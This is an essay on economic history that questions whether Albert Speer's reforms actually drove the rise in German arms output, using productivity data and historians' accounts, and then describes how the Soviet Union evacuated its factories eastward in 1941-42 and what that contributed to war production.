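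Speer inherited the system of committees and rings from Todt. Milward (1966), in *Die deutsche Kriegswirtschaft 1939-1945*, traces it to an ammunition committee that Todt's ministry set up in the summer of 1940. A tank committee followed that September. It found that its plants' use of materials, machines and energy differed by up to 500 per cent. In 1941 Todt added committees to screen new designs, after officials had calculated that meeting 90 per cent of a military specification took only 30 per cent of the effort of meeting it in full. Zilbert (1967), in *The Development of Hauptausschusse und Ringe in the German War Economy*, finds similar bodies even earlier, under the Weimar Republic.

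Most of Speer's other measures had precedents too, many of them in the Air Ministry.

| Measure credited to Speer | Earlier version | Under Speer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Committees of industrialists | Todt's ministry, for ammunition and tanks, 1940 | Across the arms industry from spring 1942 |
| Fewer designs | Air Ministry, 1938 | Deep cuts in most classes of weapon in early 1944 |
| Firms sharing their methods | Ju 88 bomber programme, from 1938 | Required through the committees |
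| Fixed-price contracts | Air Ministry, 1937 | General rule from May 1942 |
| Longer hours | Junkers, from 53 a week in 1938-39 to 58 in 1940-41 | 72 a week in aircraft plants from spring 1944 |

The change from cost-plus to fixed-price contracts mattered because the older contracts gave firms more profit when their costs were higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an aircraft costs 100,000 marks to build and the state pays the cost plus 5 per cent. The firm earns 5,000 marks. If it cuts the cost to 80,000, its profit falls to 4,000. With a fixed price of 105,000 marks, the same saving raises its profit to 10,500 marks, the limit of 10 per cent of sales that the Air Ministry at first allowed. The ministry later cut the price to match the lower costs, so a firm had some reason to hold back an improvement until just after a price cut.

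Speer's most original contribution was probably the Central Planning Board, which first met in April 1942. He sat on it with Erhard Milch, who ran aircraft procurement, and one of Göring's senior officials. The board allocated the country's steel and other scarce materials. According to Milward, officials at the economics ministry were still trying to design a workable system for allocating metal each quarter in November 1941. The board let a few men decide how much steel went to shells and how much to submarines, with some chance of keeping the total within what the mills could deliver.

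Speer did not control the whole war economy. Milch kept aircraft production, about 40 per cent of arms output, largely outside Speer's control until March 1944. Time reported that Speer took charge of all production on 2 September 1943, after handling only munitions. In January 1944, The Timaru Herald's *Germany's War Industry* described "Speer committees" spreading from arms factories to the building industry.

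### Forced labour

In March 1942 Hitler put Fritz Sauckel, the Gauleiter who had talked of shooting factory heads, in charge of replacing workers drafted into the military. Sauckel's agents brought millions of people to Germany from occupied Europe, most of them by force. According to the Nuremberg judgment on Speer (copy in the online archive PHDN), Sauckel was told at a conference in August 1942 to supply Speer with "a further million Russian laborers" by the end of October.

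Budraß and colleagues could trace the change in the workforce most closely at Heinkel's aircraft factory in Oranienburg, near Berlin. Between March 1942 and March 1944 the number of German workers there fell from about 7,100 to 3,700, while the total workforce grew from 9,300 to 11,700. Foreign civilians, many of them Russian women, filled the gap at first. In the summer of 1942 the firm decided to run more than one shift and took prisoners from the nearby concentration camp. Prisoners made up 11 per cent of the workforce that September and 53 per cent in March 1944. Other aircraft makers used fewer camp prisoners and more foreign civilians, who made up over a third of Junkers' employees by September 1943.

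These workers produced more than Nazi propaganda suggested. An Air Ministry document put the output of Russian women and skilled Czechs at 90 to 100 per cent of a German worker's, and that of other Russians at 60 to 80 per cent. Firms also paid them less, which accounts for some of the fall in the cost of German weapons.

Conditions got worse in 1944. That February, American bombers attacked the main aircraft factories for six days in a row, and the Air Ministry agreed to share control of production with Speer's ministry through a new body, the Fighter Staff. In *The Wages of Destruction*, Tooze describes Milch and Speer's deputy Karl Otto Saur touring the factories by train and punishing managers on the spot. Milch told air force engineers that he would cover for them if they broke the law to raise production. By that summer, SS subcontractors using camp labour made an estimated 35 per cent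 of the output credited to Messerschmitt's Regensburg factory. At least 20,000 people died at Flossenbürg, one of the camps that supplied the factory, and its subcamps.

Forced labour was the part of the programme that most clearly depended on dictatorship. An elected government can direct its own citizens into factories, as Britain's did, but it could hardly have treated workers like this. Forced labour also depended on conquest, since most of the workers came from countries the German army had occupied. Many of them replaced Germans the army had called up, so the total workforce grew much less than the number of foreign workers.

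### The munitions index

The figure for the tripling of output comes from Wagenführ's index for Speer's planning office. He weighted most weapons by their 1943 prices and aircraft by their weight, and set the average for January and February 1942 at 100. Output was unusually low in those two months, and Budraß and colleagues say that Speer's staff chose them to exaggerate his later achievements.

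In the figures that Harrison reproduces, munitions output per worker rose by 111 per cent from 1941 to 1944, but by 60 per cent from 1939 to 1944. With 1939 as 100, it was 75.9 in 1941 and 160 in 1944. The first 32 per cent of growth after 1941 only restored the 1939 level. Almost all of that recovery came in 1942, Speer's first year, when the index reached 99.6.

Output per worker in 1939 is the better starting point for judging how much German methods improved over the whole war. The 1941 figure shows what Speer inherited, and he deserves credit for the recovery if he caused it. If start-up problems at new plants caused most of the earlier fall, he deserves much less credit, because output per worker would have recovered under almost any minister.

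The index also included weapons made in occupied countries. In occupied Poland, arms output for the German forces nearly quadrupled between February 1942 and May 1944. This affects the productivity estimate most, because Wagenführ counted only workers inside Germany. His figures show output tripling between early 1942 and the summer of 1944 with only 30 per cent more workers, which implies that output per worker rose by about 130 per cent. If 50 of the 300 index points in 1944 came from abroad and none of the original 100 did, output per worker would have risen by 92 per cent. The real share is uncertain, and Wagenführ himself acknowledged that his productivity figure might be too high for this reason. The index also counted damaged aircraft that factories had only repaired.

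### Speer as a witness

Speer used the index for publicity during the war. In an interview with the historian Laurence Rees, Tooze describes a team of publicists who prepared slide shows of rising output for Speer to present around the country. They also worked with Goebbels' propaganda ministry to get arms factories into the newsreels. In June 1944, while the Red Army was breaking through in the east, Speer was still showing an audience the upward curve. Tooze thinks the production records Speer announced before 1944 were real, but in the autumn of that year his ministry began adding extra weeks to the last months so that output would still seem to be growing.

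After the war, Allied interrogators relied heavily on Saur, who told them much the same story of rationalization. Speer served twenty years in prison and then published his memoirs. Harrison points out that Speer and others like him had to stress the obstacles they had faced to secure their place in history. Speer's stories of muddle under Göring need particular care because they make his own achievements from 1942 look greater.

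Speer could also be careless with facts when little was at stake. He told his biographer Gitta Sereny that his father had not gone to university because there was no money left from the grandfather. But according to the first page of Speer's memoirs, the grandfather had left enough to educate all four sons. When Sereny asked him about this for *Albert Speer* (1995), he shrugged and said he hadn't thought it mattered.

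Speer had a stronger motive to mislead about forced labour. At Nuremberg he admitted using camp prisoners in the arms industry but argued that he had wanted to rely more on German workers. Yet according to the judgment, he "flatly vetoed" using Germans to fill a shortage of coal miners at a Central Planning Board meeting in April 1943, and discussed getting Russians instead. Famous Trials' *Cross-Examination of Albert Speer* also records him accepting that he approved of severe measures against workers who came late or pretended to be ill. Records made at the time are generally a better guide than his later accounts, especially when they show him saying something that didn't help his reputation.

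### The audits of seven aircraft makers

Budraß and colleagues looked for evidence that Speer's staff hadn't produced. A state-owned company audited many arms firms every year, and its reports gave their costs, prices, sales and workforces, and sometimes listed every machine they bought. The researchers used these reports for six aircraft makers and company files for a seventh, Henschel. The seven firms together made up about half of the industry. The researchers measured productivity as value added (output minus bought-in materials and parts) per manual worker.

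Productivity grew by 17.3 per cent in both 1938 and 1939, 9.2 per cent in 1940 and 6 per cent in 1941, which compounds to 59 per cent over the four years before Speer took office. It grew by only 3.5 per cent in 1942 and 3.7 per cent in 1943, or 7 per cent over his first two years. Under Speer, output grew mainly because the firms kept adding plant and workers and used their capacity more fully.

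The timing fits the Ju 88 programme. In May 1938 the Air Ministry chose the bomber as one of its main weapons, moved several firms onto it and had each specialize in certain parts. Production began in 1939, and that October each aircraft took about 100,000 working hours. By August 1941 the average at three of the firms was about 15,000, and by 1943 Junkers needed 7,000. The production lines were running smoothly around the end of 1941, just before Speer became minister. It therefore took about three and a half years to get from the decision to efficient mass production, in an industry where the state wholly or partly owned several of the largest firms.

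Managers did most of the learning, mainly by dividing the work into simpler steps and introducing assembly lines. At Siebel, the number of workers needed for the final assembly of one Ju 88 fell from 9 to 2.2 between 1941 and 1943. Individual workers can't have done most of the learning, because they didn't stay long enough. In a typical year about 40 per cent of Junkers' employees were new. Firms also collected suggestions from their workers, and Heinkel asked its camp prisoners for them too.

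Sudden orders from above could undo this progress. Heinkel's Oranienburg factory had to switch from complete He 111 bombers to Ju 88 wings in 1940, to He 177 bombers in 1942 and to fighters in 1944. It was the only one of the seven firms whose productivity kept falling. In mid-1943 the Air Ministry told Henschel to prepare to build a new heavy fighter, then cancelled the order when the factory was almost ready.

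The figures understate progress under Speer. They measure value added in marks, and the price of a Ju 88 was falling as it became cheaper to make. Junkers' cost per aircraft fell by a third between 1940-41 and 1942-43, so real productivity probably grew by much more than 3.5 per cent a year. But costs had fallen even more steeply when production began, so real productivity very likely still grew faster in the years before Speer.

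A later version of the study, *Fixed‐price contracts, learning, and outsourcing* (Budrass, Scherner and Streb, 2010), adds outsourcing as a main source of productivity growth. Some of the fall in working hours may therefore reflect outsourcing, because a firm that starts buying tail units from a supplier no longer counts the hours spent making them.

A more serious objection is that these firms worked for Milch. Speer's reforms might have transformed tank or ammunition production even if they had little effect on an industry he didn't control. However, the official index for aircraft rose about as fast as the index for all weapons. If Speer's methods had been the main cause of the boom, output should have grown noticeably faster where he was in charge. The comparison is rough, since aircraft are a large part of the total and Milch used some of the same methods, but it makes it unlikely that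 Speer's reforms had a very large effect.

*The Mirage of the German Armament Miracle in World War II* (Scherner and Streb 2016) extends the argument to the whole arms industry with revised figures for output and productivity. These show no break in 1942. Output grew throughout the war except in 1941, when both output and productivity fell, so the 1941 slump in the older figures wasn't just a product of bad statistics. Scherner and Streb attribute it to the short-term effects of outsourcing and of investment in more capital per worker. Harrison had already suggested something similar from the older figures, in which Speer's reforms look like a return to the growth of late 1939 and 1940.

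### The surge of 1944

Speer's reputation rests largely on a burst of production in the first half of 1944. According to *The Wages of Destruction*, the production index made no sustained progress between July 1943 and February 1944, then rose from 230 to 330 by July. Aircraft accounted for two thirds of the increase. Speer's ministry had only just begun to share control of the aircraft industry, so the increase looks like strong evidence for its methods.

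Tooze relies on an Air Ministry report from that summer to explain how Saur did it. Even a simple fighter took six months to go from raw material to finished aircraft, so the Fighter Staff's measures could not have their full effect before August. The Air Ministry had obtained about 560,000 extra workers during 1943 and had begun to expand engine production. It had also proposed a large fighter programme that autumn, which Saur's experts called impossible but adopted in nearly identical form once they were in charge.

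The Air Ministry wanted the credit, and some measures could work in less than six months. Longer hours, for instance, speed up the completion of half-built aircraft. But Speer told journalists in June 1944 that aircraft production had recovered so quickly because the ministry had quietly moved capacity from tanks to aircraft. Tooze thinks Speer's ministry had raised tank output in much the same way, by giving tanks first claim on resources. This fast reallocation is what the case for central command predicts, but it isn't a general improvement in how German factories worked, and each favoured programme took resources from others.

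Measuring from February probably also exaggerates the increase, because American raids had lowered output that month. The number of aircraft rose faster than their total weight, since a growing share were fighters, which are smaller than bombers.

### Whether Speer made a difference

The best argument for a real Speer effect is that he and Hitler had to overcome resistance from the armed forces in 1943 and 1944. Todt and the Air Ministry had already introduced most of the right ideas, but the generals kept asking for more types of weapons and constant changes. Harrison relies on wartime documents collected by Overy, in which German leaders worry about the cost of so many specialized weapons. These are better evidence than memoirs because nobody wrote them to explain a defeat. The number of types fell sharply only in early 1944. Munitions output per worker then rose from 132 in 1943 to at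 least 160 in 1944.

That is an increase of at least 22 per cent, and its timing fits the argument. But the aircraft industry was moving to a 72-hour week at the same time. For a worker who had been doing 58 hours, as at Junkers in 1940-41, that alone would mean 24 per cent more time at work. Other arms factories may have lengthened their hours by less, and tired people produce less per hour, so fewer designs could still explain a good part of the gain. Figures for output per hour would help settle the question.

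Speer also had more authority than Todt, whose ministry dealt mainly with the army and depended on the high command's cooperation. Speer gradually took control of most of the rival agencies' work. Someone with less power might have failed to carry out the same plans for steel or standard designs.

Continued growth wasn't guaranteed, either, because learning slows as a production run gets longer and German factories were under heavy bombing from 1943. Keeping output on its earlier trend may have been an achievement in itself. In *Machine tools and mass production in the armaments boom*, Ristuccia and Tooze (2013) compared German and American metalworking and found that investment contributed more to growth in Germany. But German productivity also rose substantially, so more machines and workers can't explain all of the growth.

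Speer probably raised output somewhat, mostly by spreading other people's methods and forcing choices between programmes. The evidence for a sudden transformation in 1942 is weak. Even with Hitler's support, Speer took about two years to get the armed forces to accept far fewer designs, which is slow for a system whose main advantage is supposed to be that orders must be obeyed.

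## How the Soviet factory evacuation was carried out

On 23 June 1941, the day after the German invasion, Stalin told the managers of the Kirov works, a tank factory in Leningrad, to look into moving to the Urals. A day later he ordered the country's main rolling mill for tank armour moved out of Mariupol, in southern Ukraine, and set up the Evacuation Council. As Harrison points out, these orders make sense only if Stalin already feared a long war deep inside Soviet territory. The leadership therefore decided very quickly, but most arms factories did not start moving until October, a delay that the historian Mikhail Mukhin attributes to organizational errors.

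### Who gave the orders

Lazar Kaganovich, the railways minister, chaired the Evacuation Council until July, when Nikolai Shvernik, the head of the trade unions, replaced him. According to Harrison's *The Soviet Defense Industry Complex in World War II* (1994), the two men and Alexei Kosygin, a deputy head of government, improvised the programme. The Council told factories when to leave and where to go, and the GKO issued its own decrees for the most important ones.

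Evacuation proposals often came from the ministries. On 5 July Vyacheslav Malyshev, the minister responsible for tanks, wrote to Stalin suggesting that the Kirov works' tank shops move to a railway wagon factory in Nizhny Tagil, in the Urals. He argued that the factory had a strong foundry, room for an assembly shop and suppliers nearby. The GKO agreed six days later, according to archival research in *Evacuation of Factories of Armor Industry in 1941* (Ermolov, 2010).

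The aircraft ministry acted even faster. Its leaders met on the morning of the invasion and by the end of the day had a programme for moving factories away from the border and setting up branches in the east, where the main plants could follow if necessary. On 25 June the government ordered machinery and key staff out of new aircraft plants in Riga, Tallinn, Minsk and two other cities, according to a decree listed in the Presidential Library's *June (starting June 22)*. In early July it put the aircraft minister, Alexei Shakhurin, in charge of relocating his whole industry. Kostyrchenko's *The Aviation Industry of the USSR* describes how the ministry then wrote rules for protecting freight, appointed agents to supervise the moves and searched for new sites.

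The central bodies also sent plenipotentiaries, officials who could give orders in their name, to the threatened regions and the receiving ones. In Leningrad they came too late. The GKO had decided on 11 July to prepare the city's tank factories for evacuation, but then postponed the start indefinitely. On 26 August it sent three of the most powerful men in the country, Molotov, Malenkov and Kosygin, to speed up the evacuation, and ordered the factories to start leaving immediately. Three days later German troops cut the last railway line. The GKO then had to send machinery across Lake Ladoga and ordered transport aircraft to fly out 10,500 workers. Some of the machinery and workers stayed in Leningrad until the siege ended.

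Leaders had a good reason to hesitate before moving a factory, because it would produce nothing during the move. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory makes 7 tanks a day and that moving it stops production for 90 days, so the country loses 630 tanks. If the factory stays and the enemy captures it at the end of those 90 days, the country loses the next three years of output, or about 7,700 tanks. Moving is then better if the chance of capture is above 8 per cent. But a tank outside Moscow in the autumn of 1941 was worth more than a tank delivered in 1943. If it was worth five times as much, moving is better only if the chance of capture is above 41 per cent.

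This may help explain the GKO's indecision over the tank factories in and around Moscow. On 9 October it ordered some of them to leave at once and the others to wait for further instructions. The next day it forbade them to send away any machinery used for the T-60, a light tank, and demanded higher output. On 19 October it ordered the evacuation of tank production to begin immediately.

### Whether there was a prewar plan

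The Soviet Union had some evacuation plans before the war, but none for moving industry on anywhere near the scale of 1941. The historian Lennart Samuelson writes in *The southern Urals as a touchstone for Soviet wartime performance* (Stockholm School of Economics) that military planners had worked on the problem since the mid-1920s. They listed important factories within range of enemy bombers and chose well-prepared sites for them in the interior. In 1940 the oil ministry's military department was also responsible for drawing up evacuation plans.

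Yet Potemkina (2023), in *Soviet Experience in Managing Evacuation Cargoes in 1941–1942*, finds that the government had no worked-out plan for a large evacuation when the war began, and Mukhin finds no comprehensive plan even for the defence industry. These findings don't really conflict with Samuelson's, because the early projects covered factories near the border, and by October 1941 the German army was approaching Moscow, far to the east. Edwards thinks Stalin avoided more ambitious planning because he feared it would encourage defeatism. This fits Stalin's order to disband Moscow's evacuation commission a few weeks before the invasion.

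Economic planning in the 1930s helped the evacuation, because the government had built very large factories in the Urals and some of them still had empty floor space in 1941. The wagon factory at Nizhny Tagil had big unused areas and its own metalworks. The tractor factory at Chelyabinsk was already preparing to make KV heavy tanks before the war. Without these plants, many of the evacuated factories would have arrived at building sites.

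### Dismantling, loading and the journey

Once the evacuation order arrived, staff had to take the factory apart and load it onto trains. In Zaporozhye, in Ukraine, workers at two aircraft-industry plants dismantled the machinery in four days and shipped it out in eleven, on almost 3,000 wagons. German guns fired on them from across the Dnieper as they worked. At an aircraft factory in Taganrog, dismantling took three days. Kostyrchenko, who reports these times, writes admiringly about the ministry and relies heavily on its files. Workers may also have been this fast partly because they left things behind.

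The aircraft ministry tried to keep factories in less immediate danger working until the last moment. It first sent away spare machinery, raw materials, documents and workers with large families, and set up a branch of each factory in the east. One Moscow factory made both MiG-3 fighters and Il-2 ground-attack aircraft. Its managers planned to move the fighter line first and restart it in Kuibyshev, on the Volga, just as the last Il-2s left the Moscow factory.

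The railways were already carrying troops and supplies to the front. Troop trains had priority, so evacuation trains sometimes waited on sidings for days. Aircraft factories travelled as far as 5,000 kilometres, and some took four months to arrive. *Putting Up Moscow* (Holmes, 2011) describes the education ministry's move from Moscow to Kirov, about 850 kilometres to the north-east. The journey normally took about twelve hours, but it took five days in July and twelve days or more in October.

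Many wagons lost their papers or never had any, so nobody along the line knew whose machines they held or where to send them. The Kolomna locomotive works, which also made tanks, avoided this problem in one of the best-organized moves. Its director posted his own people at every station on the route to report where each train was, and the factory sent off 3,260 wagons and lost very little.

### New sites and restarting production

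The aircraft ministry preferred to move an evacuated factory into one that did related work, or into the unfinished buildings of a new plant. If it found neither, it took over other premises. The host usually had to make room. The GKO told managers at the Ural turbine works, which received the Kirov works' diesel-engine shop, to dismantle and store any machinery that could not be used to make diesels.

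Destinations often changed on the way or soon after arrival. The GKO first assigned the Kirov works to Nizhny Tagil, then sent it to Chelyabinsk because Nizhny Tagil had to take a factory from Kharkov. It redirected three of the Moscow-area tank factories from Tashkent to Sverdlovsk, in the Urals. Leningrad's tank factory no. 174 was still unloading in Chkalov (now Orenburg) when the GKO merged it with a factory in Omsk, in Siberia. It made its first tanks there in June 1942, about nine months after the order to leave Leningrad.

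To restart production quickly, managers ignored ordinary engineering practice. Isaak Zaltsman, the director of the Kirov works, had machine tools installed in half-built shops, sometimes without concrete foundations. Vasily Emelyanov, a defence-industry manager, needed to set up a large press in Chelyabinsk in the autumn of 1941 to stamp parts for tank turrets. This would have taken four to six months in peacetime. The plant's managers put camp beds and food beside the press so that work never had to stop, set a target of 17 days and had it running within two weeks.

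The three factories from the Moscow area, now merged in Sverdlovsk, finished their first tank on 15 December, eight weeks after the order to move immediately and three weeks after their deadline. But Harrison notes that some other factories evacuated in 1941 were still idle at the end of 1942 because they had no workers.

### From Kharkov to Nizhny Tagil

What happened could be far from what the GKO had planned, as it was at Factory no. 183 in Kharkov, a locomotive works where engineers had designed the T-34 tank. During the summer the Soviet leadership hoped to stop the Germans at the Dnieper, well to the west of the city. It lost that hope when German tanks broke through behind Kiev, and on 12 September the GKO ordered the evacuation of Kharkov's tank factories.

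The plan for factory no. 183 was careful. Half of the machinery and staff would go to Nizhny Tagil by 10 November while the rest went on making at least seven tanks a day in Kharkov. The second half would leave only when the first was producing there. The authorities specified the number of railway wagons, ordered two more steel furnaces for the Nizhny Tagil site, and planned wooden housing there for 40,000 people by 1 January.

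The Germans advanced too quickly for the two-stage plan, so on 4 October the GKO abandoned it and told the factory to have everything out by 15 October. Malyshev's order passing this on is dated 7 October, which left the factory nine days at most. The GKO wanted tank production to restart by 15 November, and Malyshev cut fifteen days from that deadline. German troops entered Kharkov on 25 October.

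According to reports written just after the last trains left, all the machinery had gone except items such as boilers and cranes that nobody could move. Later counts showed much greater losses. Of the nearly 18,000 workers the factory had employed in 1940, only 2,859 reached Nizhny Tagil, along with fewer than half of its engineers and technicians. About 1,500 wagons of evacuated machinery arrived there, although planners had expected 2,100 from factory no. 183 alone. On 30 December another 320 of the factory's wagons were still missing. Ermolov treats these as lost, but some of the machines may have ended up in other factories, since he mentions that the tank plants replaced part of their own losses by taking freight whose owner nobody could identify.

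The factory assembled its first 25 tanks in Nizhny Tagil on 8 December, twelve weeks after the original order. Workers had put them together from parts brought from Kharkov, so they don't prove that the factory was working properly. (Harrison writes that the Kharkov tractor factory was delivering tanks again after seven weeks. He may mean the same 25 tanks, because the GKO had divided the tractor factory's machinery among five other plants.) Making new parts was much harder, partly because the director, Yuri Maksarev, had probably rushed to install machines without thinking enough about where they should go. In February the government replaced him with Zaltsman, and in March the factory made more tanks than it had in any month in Kharkov. Housing was also far behind schedule. By the end of February the builders had finished enough for 20,000 people, much of it dugouts that flooded in the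 spring, and some of the staff ran away.

The factory therefore exceeded its previous output about six months after it was ordered to move. This is extremely fast for a factory that had lost most of its workforce, but it depended heavily on the host factory. Ermolov attributes the tank industry's recovery partly to the capacity of the receiving factories and partly to simpler production methods. If the wagon factory contributed much of the floor space, steel and skilled labour, then tank production at Nizhny Tagil resulted as much from converting an existing factory as from evacuating another.

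The earliest and smoothest move was that of the Kirov works' diesel shop, which left Leningrad in July, when there was still time to load each section's machines together. Its 16 trains, carrying 1,022 machines and 3,260 staff, had all reached Sverdlovsk by 15 August. Even so, the new diesel factory made only 204 of the 500 engines planned for 1941.

### How much was moved

Of the 1,523 enterprises in the usual Soviet count, 667 went to the Urals, 308 to Kazakhstan and Central Asia, 244 to western Siberia, 226 to the Volga region and 78 to eastern Siberia. Mukhin counts 1,350 large defence enterprises in the second half of 1941. Holmes reports estimates of the total from 1,500 to 2,500.

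Part of the disagreement probably comes from people counting different things. The Kharkov tractor factory left as one enterprise and arrived as five batches of machinery, while three factories from the Moscow area arrived as one. Local archives may also include small workshops and parts of factories that national lists leave out. Samuelson reports that archivists have found 329 enterprises or parts of enterprises in the Chelyabinsk region alone, substantially more than historians had assumed. Potemkina and Klimanov note in *Contemporary Russian Historiography and Perspectives on the Study of Industrial Evacuation* (2020) that nobody in Russia has yet written a comprehensive study, so better totals may still emerge.

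Estimates of the freight agree more closely. Harrison gives a total of a million wagonloads, and Holmes cites an average of 165,000 wagons of industrial equipment a month in the second half of 1941, or about 990,000 in all. Harrison roughly estimates that the evacuation involved up to an eighth of all Soviet industrial assets. The share was far higher in the aircraft industry, where Kostyrchenko says 85 per cent of enterprises relocated.

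The number of people evacuated is much less certain. VVS Air War, a blog about Soviet aviation, says that about 10 million workers went with the factories, which can't be right because Soviet industry employed only about 14 million people in 1940 and most of them did not move. The number probably comes from estimates of everyone who went east by rail in 1941, including children and pensioners. Estimates for all civilian evacuees vary widely (16.5 to 25 million, according to Holmes) because the authorities registered some of them, while others fled and were never officially counted.

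Records from individual factories suggest that machines travelled more reliably than their operators did.

| Factory | Staff before | Staff moved | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kharkov tank works no. 183 (workers only) | 17,988 | 2,859 | 16% |
| Three tank factories in the Moscow area | 11,527 | 3,513 | 30% |
| Leningrad aircraft factory no. 23 | over 7,000 | 3,576 | about 50% |
| Rybinsk aircraft-engine factory no. 26 | 24,500 | about 14,000 | 57% |

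The tank factory figures are Ermolov's and the aircraft factory figures come from VVS Air War. They aren't strictly comparable. Some staff from the Moscow area went to other ministries' plants along with side products such as motorcycle engines, and the army had called up many men everywhere. But a factory that arrived with a sixth of its workers clearly had to train a mostly new workforce. Ermolov says the tank industry replaced the workers it had lost but not their skills.

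### The second wave in 1942

When the Germans advanced again in the summer of 1942, the GKO created a new evacuation commission, also under Shvernik. According to Soviet histories, this wave moved about 150 large enterprises, a tenth as many as the first. Much of what left the south was food and fuel. The authorities had shipped 31,500 tonnes of oil products from the port of Tuapse by late August and taken 152,800 tonnes of grain out of the Stavropol region, north of the Caucasus, by the end of September.

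Some of the equipment evacuated earlier had not been moved far enough. In September 1941 the GKO had assigned part of the Kharkov tractor factory's machinery to two factories in Stalingrad, which became a battlefield less than a year later. Sending everything to Siberia would have avoided this, but the wagons would have taken much longer to return for the next load.

Potemkina finds that the flow of evacuated freight stopped by the autumn of 1942, around the time officials finally had a working system for storing and recording it.

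### Central orders and local initiative

Historians disagree about how much the evacuation owed to central control. Potemkina contrasts three views of Soviet wartime management as a whole. Sorokin credits extreme centralization, including its harshness, with mobilizing the country's resources. The economist Paul Gregory thinks a system built on unconditional obedience left people no incentive to show initiative, and he calls harmonious central planning a myth. Oleg Khlevniuk argues that initiative from below corrected the failures of the central plan.

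The freight without papers is a good test of these views because the government first tried to control it from Moscow. In July 1941 the government ordered 17 depots to store it, and within two weeks it needed 16 more. Vladimir, a town east of Moscow, received 104 wagons but had storage for only 50. Gosplan wanted regular reports from every depot so that it could decide who got each machine, and at first it released nothing without government approval. The reports came in late, while factories and regions sent many requests to use the freight stored near them.

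This arrangement lasted about a month. At the end of July a deputy head of Gosplan proposed letting the regions hand over food and military supplies themselves, and on 28 August he asked permission to allocate machinery without asking the government each time. In October ammunition ministry officials got the right to visit depots, pick out the machines they needed and do the paperwork afterwards. Regional governments increasingly decided the rest. Local control had problems too. In Penza, south-east of Moscow, regional officials bypassed the man responsible for the depots and gave away machinery and materials, and inspectors from Moscow confirmed his complaint. Goldman and Filtzer, in *Fortress Dark and Stern*, also describe official corruption alongside what they see as one of the great feats of the war.

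The handling of freight therefore fits Khlevniuk's view best, though loose freight was something central planners were likely to handle badly. Moscow had more control over where large factories went. Holmes found the Evacuation Council's records full of orders that officials cancelled, reinstated and sometimes never carried out. He quotes the historian Rebecca Manley, who studied evacuation to Tashkent and called the Council's charts "but pieces of paper, with little real effect". This seems too harsh for the most important arms plants. Factory no. 183 missed nearly every deadline and lost much of what it was supposed to bring, but it did go to Nizhny Tagil, where the wagon factory took it in. Local governments could more easily resist evacuated institutions with less power. Officials in Kirov resisted the education ministry's demands for buildings and food more and more boldly, but it would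 have been much riskier to resist a tank factory's demands.

Sanford Lieberman, an American political scientist who studied the industrial evacuation in the early 1980s, had already questioned the Soviet account of a well-planned operation. The archives support him, but they also show that central power helped. The GKO could merge two giant factories with one decree because the state owned both, which was the advantage Voznesensky claimed for the Soviet system. It could also dismiss a director after two bad months. These powers helped most when someone below the GKO had already worked out how to use them, as Malyshev had when he recommended Nizhny Tagil.

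Other governments moved factories during the war without a command economy. Nationalist China, also a dictatorship, shipped several hundred mostly small factories inland after Japan invaded in 1937. In Britain, after German bombers wrecked the main Spitfire works in Southampton in September 1940, the government requisitioned garages, laundries and other premises across southern England and spread production among them. The British example shows that an elected government could take over private property for factories within days. It doesn't prove that a democracy could have moved 1,500 factories, because the distances were short and the machinery would have filled only a tiny fraction of the Soviet trains.

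## What the evacuation added to Soviet war output, and what it cost

Soviet arms output surged in the summer of 1941, before most arms factories had begun to move. It fell that autumn, while many of them were on trains, and then grew through 1942 until it was close to its wartime peak. So the evacuation can't explain the surge in 1941, and it explains only part of the growth in 1942, because factories that never moved also contributed.

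### Munitions output by quarter

Harrison gives these monthly averages, mostly from Soviet archives. (The aircraft figure for April to June 1941 is an average for the first half of the year.)

| Monthly average | Aircraft | Heavy and medium tanks | Light tanks | Guns | Shells, bombs and mortar rounds (millions) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1941, April to June | 993 | 365 | 90 | 2,020 | 5.3 |
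| July to September | 2,200 | 477 | 184 | 4,605 | 9.9 |
| October to December | 1,059 | 384 | 348 | 5,644 | 8.7 |
| 1942, January to March | 1,247 | 715 | 845 | 7,990 | 6.3 |
| April to June | 2,001 | 1,084 | 1,029 | 9,889 | 8.7 |
| July to September | 2,463 | 1,549 | 818 | 12,781 | 13.7 |
| October to December | 2,768 | 1,688 | 512 | 12,037 | 14.7 |

Harrison attributes the rise in Soviet war output in the summer of 1941 to spare capacity, longer hours and civilian factories that had made some weapons before the war.

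Aircraft output halved in the last quarter of 1941. Monthly output of anti-aircraft guns fell from 911 to 201, and of cartridges from 510 million to 284 million. Output fell partly because factories were in transit and partly because their civilian suppliers were failing. According to an official report that Harrison quotes, industrial production at the end of 1941 was half its prewar level. Factories had almost stopped making ball bearings and cable, and the railways were loading about a third as many wagons as before the war.

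Aircraft output didn't pass its summer 1941 level until the third quarter of 1942. If the factories had kept making 2,200 a month, they would have built about 6,900 more aircraft in the nine months between. This overstates the output lost to the evacuation itself, because some of the factories would have lost their suppliers or fallen to the Germans if they had stayed. Tank output recovered much sooner. Light tanks filled part of the gap at first, since car factories could build them with lorry engines.

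By the last quarter of 1942, total Soviet munitions output was within 5 per cent of its peak. Production of tanks and guns had already levelled off, while production of aircraft and shells was still growing.

### Where the output of 1942 came from

There is no reliable estimate of how much of the 1942 output came from evacuated factories. Even defining that share is hard, because evacuated factories so often merged with the local ones that took them in. Omsk's regional statistics office reports that the region's industrial output in 1942 was 3.3 times the 1940 level, but doesn't separate the evacuated plants from the local ones.

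A rough split is possible for aircraft, because Harrison lists how many the eight largest factories built from 1941 to 1945.

| Aircraft factories | Share of wartime output |
| --- | --- |
| Gorky, Saratov and Novosibirsk, which stayed where they were | 33% |
| Four that moved to Kuibyshev and Kazan | 38% |
| One in Moscow, on a site that another factory had left | 6% |
| 26 smaller factories | 23% |

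These totals include aircraft that the four relocated factories had built before they moved. On the other hand, Novosibirsk took in machinery from elsewhere, and some of the smaller factories had moved too. The evacuation's share of the 1942 output could therefore be well above or below 38 per cent. (Harrison also writes that the share of Soviet aircraft factories east of the Urals rose from 7 to 77 per cent between 1940 and 1942. This can't describe output unless it counts the Volga cities as eastern, because factories west of the Urals built about two thirds of wartime aircraft.)

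The contribution of cities that Germany never took is even clearer for tanks. According to published factory totals for 1942, Nizhny Tagil, where the Kharkov factory had gone, built about 5,700 of some 12,600 T-34s. A shipyard in Gorky and the tractor factory in Stalingrad together built about 5,200. The Gorky car factory made roughly half of the year's light tanks. These three plants built about two fifths of all Soviet tanks that year, although the Stalingrad factory stopped production when the battle reached it. So the evacuated factories and the plants that hosted them built at most about three fifths.

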